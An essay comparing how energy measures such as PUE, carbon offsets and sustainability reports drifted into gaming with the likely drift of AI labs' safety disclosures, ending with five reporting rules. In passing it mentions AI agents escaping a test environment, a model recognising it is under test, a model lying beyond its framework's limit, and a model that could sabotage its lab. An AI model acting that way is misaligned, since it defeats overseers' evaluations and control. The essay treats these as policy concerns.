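1. Energy measures drifted from their purpose when the companies they applied to helped shape the rules, gained from better scores and faced weak checks.
2. AI safety disclosures share these conditions.
3. Nothing specific to AI offsets them.
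4. Similar drift is therefore likely in AI, unless the conditions change.

Drift here covers both gaming and false reporting.

### PUE saved energy even though companies designed it

Companies designed PUE, competed on it and reported it themselves, yet the average overhead for each unit of computing energy fell by about two-thirds between 2007 and 2026. PUE is the best evidence that these conditions aren't enough on their own to ruin a measure.

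Their effect seems to depend on whether gaming is cheaper than real improvement. Suppose the operator of a wasteful site can either cut 50 kW of overhead with $5,000 of blanking plates or move 50 kW of battery losses into the racks for $100,000. It will buy the plates. Once it has made all the cheap savings, the next real 50 kW cut might require a $1 million cooling plant, so moving the batteries becomes the cheaper way to improve its score. A measure can therefore do a lot of good for years and then start to mislead, even if the same people write the rule and check the figures throughout.

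Measures set by governments don't guarantee honest figures either. US regulators wrote the emissions rules for diesel cars, and Volkswagen cheated with software that recognized the official test and cut emissions only during the test. This was fraud rather than gaming. Suvrat Dhanorkar, who studies corporate sustainability at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes in Katie Couric Media's *Companies Are Hyping AI the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability* that the scandal cost the company more than $30 billion.

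The audit experiment in Gujarat helps separate the effect of checks from the effect of who wrote the rule. The state set the pollution limits and kept them the same throughout, but false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent under the new audit system. The argument's first step therefore puts too little blame on weak checks and somewhat too much on industry authorship. Authorship still matters for gaming, because even an honest auditor has to accept a figure that follows a badly written rule.

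### Sustainability reports became vaguer as reporting spread

PUE, certificates and offsets are only three cases, and people may remember them because they went wrong. *What Do Sustainability Disclosures Disclose?* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a much broader sample of more than 15,000 sustainability documents, issued between 1998 and 2023 by over 2,100 companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares.

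The researchers used large language models to read the documents sentence by sentence. They measured how specific each report was, how much quantitative evidence it gave, how much bad news it disclosed and how much "fluff" it contained. Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds* gives the last measure as a ratio:

Fluff ratio = vague or meaningless sentences ÷ all sentences

Reporting and the use of voluntary reporting frameworks both surged after 2015. Over the same period, the average report became less specific, less quantitative and fluffier, although it had more tables and figures. Newcomers with thin reports explain part of the decline. But reports from companies that first reported in 2015 or earlier also became less specific and less quantitative, and there was little sign that companies improved with practice. Adopting a framework made no consistent difference.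 Companies that used the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, for example, published more tables but fewer numbers relative to the length of the text.

These are associations, and companies that adopt a framework may already have differed from the rest. The measures are also proxies. Maximilian Müller, an accounting expert at the University of Cologne, told Trellis that companies need more text to explain their methods as they disclose more. If a report grows from 100 sentences to 300 and its quantitative sentences increase from 40 to 90, the amount of hard information more than doubles, but the quantitative share falls from 40 to 30 percent. The study shows that hard information became more diluted, but it doesn't show that the amount decreased.

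The study also did not measure whether companies with better reports polluted less. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined that question in Europe and concluded that voluntary reporting had failed to align companies' environmental disclosures with their actual performance. It also warns that the choice of measure affects which companies appear to be greenwashing.

Kim argues in *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* that companies quickly took the steps whose absence outsiders would easily notice, such as publishing a report or adopting a named framework, but stalled on the content because people disagree about what good disclosure looks like. AI companies show a similar pattern so far. Twelve had published safety frameworks by December 2025, but their median score in SaferAI's assessment was 18 percent.

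Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a nonprofit that technology companies founded, would extend sustainability reporting to AI. It builds on several of the standards that Kim and colleagues studied. A company would report the metrics and targets it uses, and could leave out anything immaterial, meaning unlikely to influence a reader's decisions. The draft is a reasonable checklist, but Kim and colleagues' study gives little reason to expect adopting it to make reports more informative by itself.

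### What laboratories gain from a good result

Laboratories write their own safety frameworks and mostly choose who checks them, so two of the three conditions clearly apply. The third, a reward for a good score, is less obvious, because customers choose an AI model mainly for what it can do, and much of a safety disclosure is prose, with no single number to improve.

The main reward for a favorable result is that a model below a capability threshold can ship sooner and with fewer safeguards. Holden Karnofsky has described how strongly this pushed Anthropic toward finding that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Companies can also weaken their commitments about how they will respond to a bad result. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk.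 The index's seven reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at certain danger levels.

But AI companies also have some incentive to report alarming results. A high score on a hacking test makes a model look powerful as well as dangerous, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both declared that they had crossed their own thresholds. Data center operators gain nothing by announcing a bad PUE. Drift in AI may therefore be less one-sided than it was in energy.

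The checks are also changing. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* criticizes version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy for letting the company judge whether a report was redacted heavily enough to require a full outside review. However, *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that METR has been able to publish its assessments of Anthropic without the company's approval since October 2026. It also reports that eight US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. No court has ruled on the allegations, but consumer law could let outsiders test safety claims without relying on a company's own framework.

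### Earlier comparisons with greenwashing

People have compared AI safety claims with greenwashing for several years. A 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Safetywashing* but unrelated to the later study of benchmarks, opened with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the preserve and millions on advertising it. The essay proposed the word "safetywashing" for the practice of AI companies misleadingly presenting their work as good for safety, though a commenter remembered hearing the word among AI ethics researchers in 2018. The essay also granted that greenwashing can do some good. For example, hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels save the hotel money, and probably save a little water too.

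*Beware safety-washing* (January 2023) described how a company might safety-wash by picking whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or by promoting its safety team in the press while giving the team little power. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) warned that internal audits easily turn into safety-washing.

Dhanorkar's comparison is about "AI washing", a broader category that includes exaggerating what AI can do. Dhanorkar counts 84 sets of AI ethics principles by 2019 and more than 200 by 2023. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* makes a similar point about climate finance, where overlapping initiatives confused investors. Dhanorkar recommends common metrics, independent verification and penalties.

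The best reply came in a comment on *Beware safety-washing*. The commenter wrote that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The term "safety-washing" could then be used against anyone who favors a different approach. The essay's author accepted this danger but doubted that people know the right approach to climate or animal welfare as well as the comment implied. Research on carbon offsets supports that doubt, since two careful estimates of how many deforestation credits were real differ by a factor of about four.

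The reply works as a defense for a laboratory that has made an unusual but honest choice about how to pursue safety, but not for one that breaks its own promise or leaves out a bad result. When xAI released a model that lied more often than the company's own framework allowed, critics could object without knowing the correct approach to safety.

### A disaster of the company's own making

Most of the harm from a data center's emissions falls on people other than its operator. An AI laboratory, however, might be among the first victims of its own model, which could steal its secrets, sabotage its research or ruin its reputation. This risk partly offsets the pressure to report good news. For example, after its agents escaped from a test environment, OpenAI tightened its controls before any law required it to.

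Fear of disaster isn't enough, though, because a company's losses have a ceiling. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a laboratory $20 billion, with a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. If the laboratory is worth $1 trillion, that is the most its owners can lose:

Expected loss to the owners: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Expected loss to everyone: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

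The release is a good bet for the owners but a terrible one for everyone else. If a competitor would release a similar model anyway, the laboratory faces much of the danger whether or not it waits, so it has even less reason to hold back. BP had strong financial reasons to prevent the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but the spill still happened. One spill doesn't prove that self-interest is useless, but self-interest is better at preventing frequent, visible accidents than rare, enormous ones.

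Personal conviction may also help. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the leaders of AI companies mean what they say about the danger, since they gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half also saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This is good evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger to sell products or win favorable rules. But sincere people can still game safety disclosures by setting a threshold too high or cutting a test short before a launch.

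### Safety has no meter

Anyone with access to a data center can meter its electricity in kilowatt-hours, but safety has no such unit. This weakens the comparison with PUE, because laboratories have no safety figure on which to compete for small improvements. It also makes distortions harder to catch in AI. An operator can distort PUE by moving its battery losses into the racks, but the site still draws 1,500 kW and the electricity bill doesn't fall. Nothing comparable reveals that a laboratory's test has missed a dangerous ability until someone uses that ability.

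Energy accounting also includes quantities that nobody can meter, and many safety claims resemble those more closely:

| Question about energy | How an outsider could answer it | Similar question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| How much electricity did the site use? | Read the meter | Was the safety filter on? |
| How much of it did clean power cover, hour by hour? | Compare meter readings with certificates | How often did a monitor flag misbehavior in logged work? |
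| How much deforestation did an offset prevent? | Estimate what would have happened without it | How much harm did a safeguard prevent? |

Carbon offsets depend on an estimate of something nobody can observe, and most of the credits that researchers examined represented no real reductions in emissions. AI laboratories' most important claims, about catastrophes that their safeguards would prevent, depend on the same kind of estimate.

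When nobody can measure a result, assessors can judge how the company works instead. *Human Rights and ESG Assessments* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes how assessors of environmental and social performance do this. If a company can't establish the conditions at every supplier, they ask whether it made its best effort to find out. NTIA suggests that AI evaluations might do the same, but also cites a warning that certificates for vaguely defined goals can become "cheap talk". A laboratory could follow every step of a testing procedure and still use tests that are too easy. NTIA adds that environmental and social auditing became more standardized once investors and others demanded clarity and governments required or encouraged better reporting, so a field can improve without a single unit of measurement.

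### Mistakes that nobody can restate

The comparison is weaker when it comes to the harm an error can cause. A company can correct a wrong carbon figure in its next report. The carbon dioxide stays in the air, but later cuts can make up for part of it, and no single company's error determines how much the planet warms. If a laboratory wrongly judges a model safe and someone uses it to start a pandemic, correcting the assessment won't undo the harm.

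Small errors also add up differently. In the earlier example of a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models, about 2.4 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. A carbon total that is 2.4 percent too low is a minor problem. But if a laboratory releases ten models that passed, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is:

1 − 0.976¹⁰ ≈ 22%

Rules for other products have often improved only after something went wrong. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a March 2026 essay, gave the example of American medicines. Until 1962, manufacturers could sell a drug without first proving that it was safe and effective, and that changed after public outcry over a disaster. Energy measures also improved by trial and error. Dhanorkar writes that corporate sustainability took more than 25 years to go from a first framework to mandatory standards.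 *Governing the unprecedented climate lessons to AI safety* warns that AI may compress decades of risk into a few rounds of training.

Irreversibility makes drift in AI disclosures more harmful but no more likely. It also applies only to the worst dangers. Other failures can be fixed, as when a laboratory discovers its filters were off and turns them back on.

### Whether only insiders can write the first standards

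If industry control causes some of the drift, one remedy is for outsiders to write the rules, but few outsiders know enough about the most capable models. The commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* who gave the example of American medicines also defended the movement of staff between AI companies and evaluators for this reason. The commenter compared it to financial regulators hiring from Wall Street because they need people who understand the system.

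The argument is right about some parts of a standard. People who work with a model every day know best how to draw out its abilities, just as engineers knew where to put the meters for PUE. But *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* argued in 2023 that existing risk management practices would have been a better starting point than the first AI safety frameworks. SaferAI's later assessment supports part of this, since many companies scored zero for established practices such as internal audit.

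Governments can also adopt an industry's formula but set the limit themselves, as China and Germany did with PUE. For AI, laboratories could help write the tests while someone else decides how much risk is acceptable and what happens when a model fails. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* who had studied the Fair Trade movement took a similar view. Large companies' involvement seemed to have weakened Fair Trade standards and led to more weak certification schemes, but the commenter still thought shutting AI laboratories out of safety decisions would be counterproductive.

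Better disclosure is not enough on its own, whoever designs it. EDHEC Climate Institute's *The Tragedy of the Tragedy of the Horizon* argues that climate disclosure was supposed to prompt action but became a substitute for it. The energy cases still suggest five rules that would make AI disclosures harder to misread.

### Publish the components as well as the ratio

A PUE of 1.50 doesn't show how much energy a site uses. If operators also published total energy and computing energy, readers could see that removing the server fans in the earlier example saved 80 kW even though it raised PUE.

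The same rule would have helped readers assess Anthropic's August 2026 conclusion that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. It would require Anthropic to publish the estimate and its inputs as well, because the conclusion alone doesn't show how narrow the margin was (METR calculated 1.97).

Those inputs could help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted similar evidence from METR's November assessment. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that disclosing a metric can also make it easier to game, but adds that outsiders can't properly understand a system without knowing its metrics.

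The rule would not expose the battery trick. An operator that moves 50 kW of losses into its racks reports 1,500 kW in total and 1,050 kW for computing. A second operator that cuts 50 kW of cooling and adds 50 kW of servers reports the same numbers. Telling them apart would require a breakdown that lists battery losses separately.

### Report by two methods

Meta's location-based Scope 2 emissions for 2024 were about 4,400 times its market-based emissions, so readers need both figures to see how much Meta's purchases lower the market-based total. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) argues that location-based accounting should be mandatory for AI services because market-based figures can obscure the services' effect on the climate.

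An AI lab can make the same comparison by testing a model without safeguards and then with them. For its test of GPT-6 Astra's tacit laboratory knowledge, OpenAI gave no score for a version trained not to refuse, so Astra's underlying score could be anywhere from 63 to 90 percent.

The extra version of the model, without safeguards, costs money to make and would be dangerous if stolen. Reporting two figures also lets a company choose which one to emphasize, and Amazon gives its location-based figure only in a footnote. Reporting both doesn't help when both methods miss the same thing. Neither Scope 2 method shows whether a solar farm would have been built without the buyer, and a model may recognize that it is being tested whether or not its safeguards are on.

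### Fix the boundary beforehand

In 2017 Google stopped offsetting some emissions from making its servers but continued to call its operations carbon neutral. It had sensible reasons, but a company that can change what its claim covers can keep the claim true indefinitely.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think shows why the boundary should be precise. A rule requiring new safety evaluations after a gain of, say, 10 points on a named benchmark would have settled the dispute, because Deep Think scored 53 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on a test of abstract reasoning.

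But a fixed boundary can become outdated, and a single benchmark is easy to game. Anthropic once promised to test its models with a sixfold safety margin, then found that it couldn't measure the margin reliably.

The rule also fails if the boundary is in the wrong place from the start. System cards, for example, can miss dangers from models that a company uses only internally. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written research with leading staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

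### Restate old figures after a rule change

If companies switch from annual to hourly matching, their reported emissions may rise even as their purchases improve. The solar-powered data center in the earlier example reported no emissions under annual matching but 640 tonnes a day under hourly matching. Suppose it adds batteries in the year the rule changes, so that clean power covers half of its electricity use instead of a third. Ignoring battery losses, its reported emissions still rise from zero to 480 tonnes a day, though they would have risen to 640 without the batteries.

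| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Without restatement | 0 tonnes | 480 tonnes |
| With restatement | 640 tonnes | 480 tonnes |

The first row looks like a setback and the second shows a 25 percent improvement.

OpenAI partly followed this rule when it replaced two of its biology tests for Astra, because it reported the old results one last time. A full restatement would also include several older models' scores on the new tests, so readers could follow the trend. This takes computing power and staff time, and a company could abuse it by restating its starting point to make later progress look larger.

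Sometimes the data needed to restate old results doesn't exist. Google began using certificates with hourly records only in 2025, so a company may be unable to restate its 2019 purchases reliably. A laboratory may have lost access to the exact tools it used with an older model, or may find that the new test questions are too hard to produce a useful score for that model.

### Keep a diagnostic measure from becoming a ranking

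People used PUE to rank data centers despite early warnings, and governments later used it to set legal limits. Many of its faults hardly matter to an engineer checking whether a building is improving, but they become serious when a city closes sites that exceed a limit.

Pretraining loss may be at the same stage now. OpenAI's engineers used it to track their own progress before Pachocki proposed using it to compare developers. Under this rule, developers would publish their loss curves as a warning of sudden progress, but nobody would rank developers by them or base a limit on them. That seems right while developers use different test texts.

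A purely diagnostic measure has the drawback of putting less pressure on anyone to improve. Competition over PUE probably encouraged some of the energy savings, and a government can't enforce a limit without choosing something to measure.

Outsiders can rank companies on almost anything the companies publish. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and moved xAI from fourth place to seventh. Its grades rest largely on public documents, so a company might raise its grade by publishing more without becoming safer. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. Yet five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said companies had at first shown little or no interest in taking part. The ranking may have persuaded some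 of them to answer questions they would otherwise have ignored.
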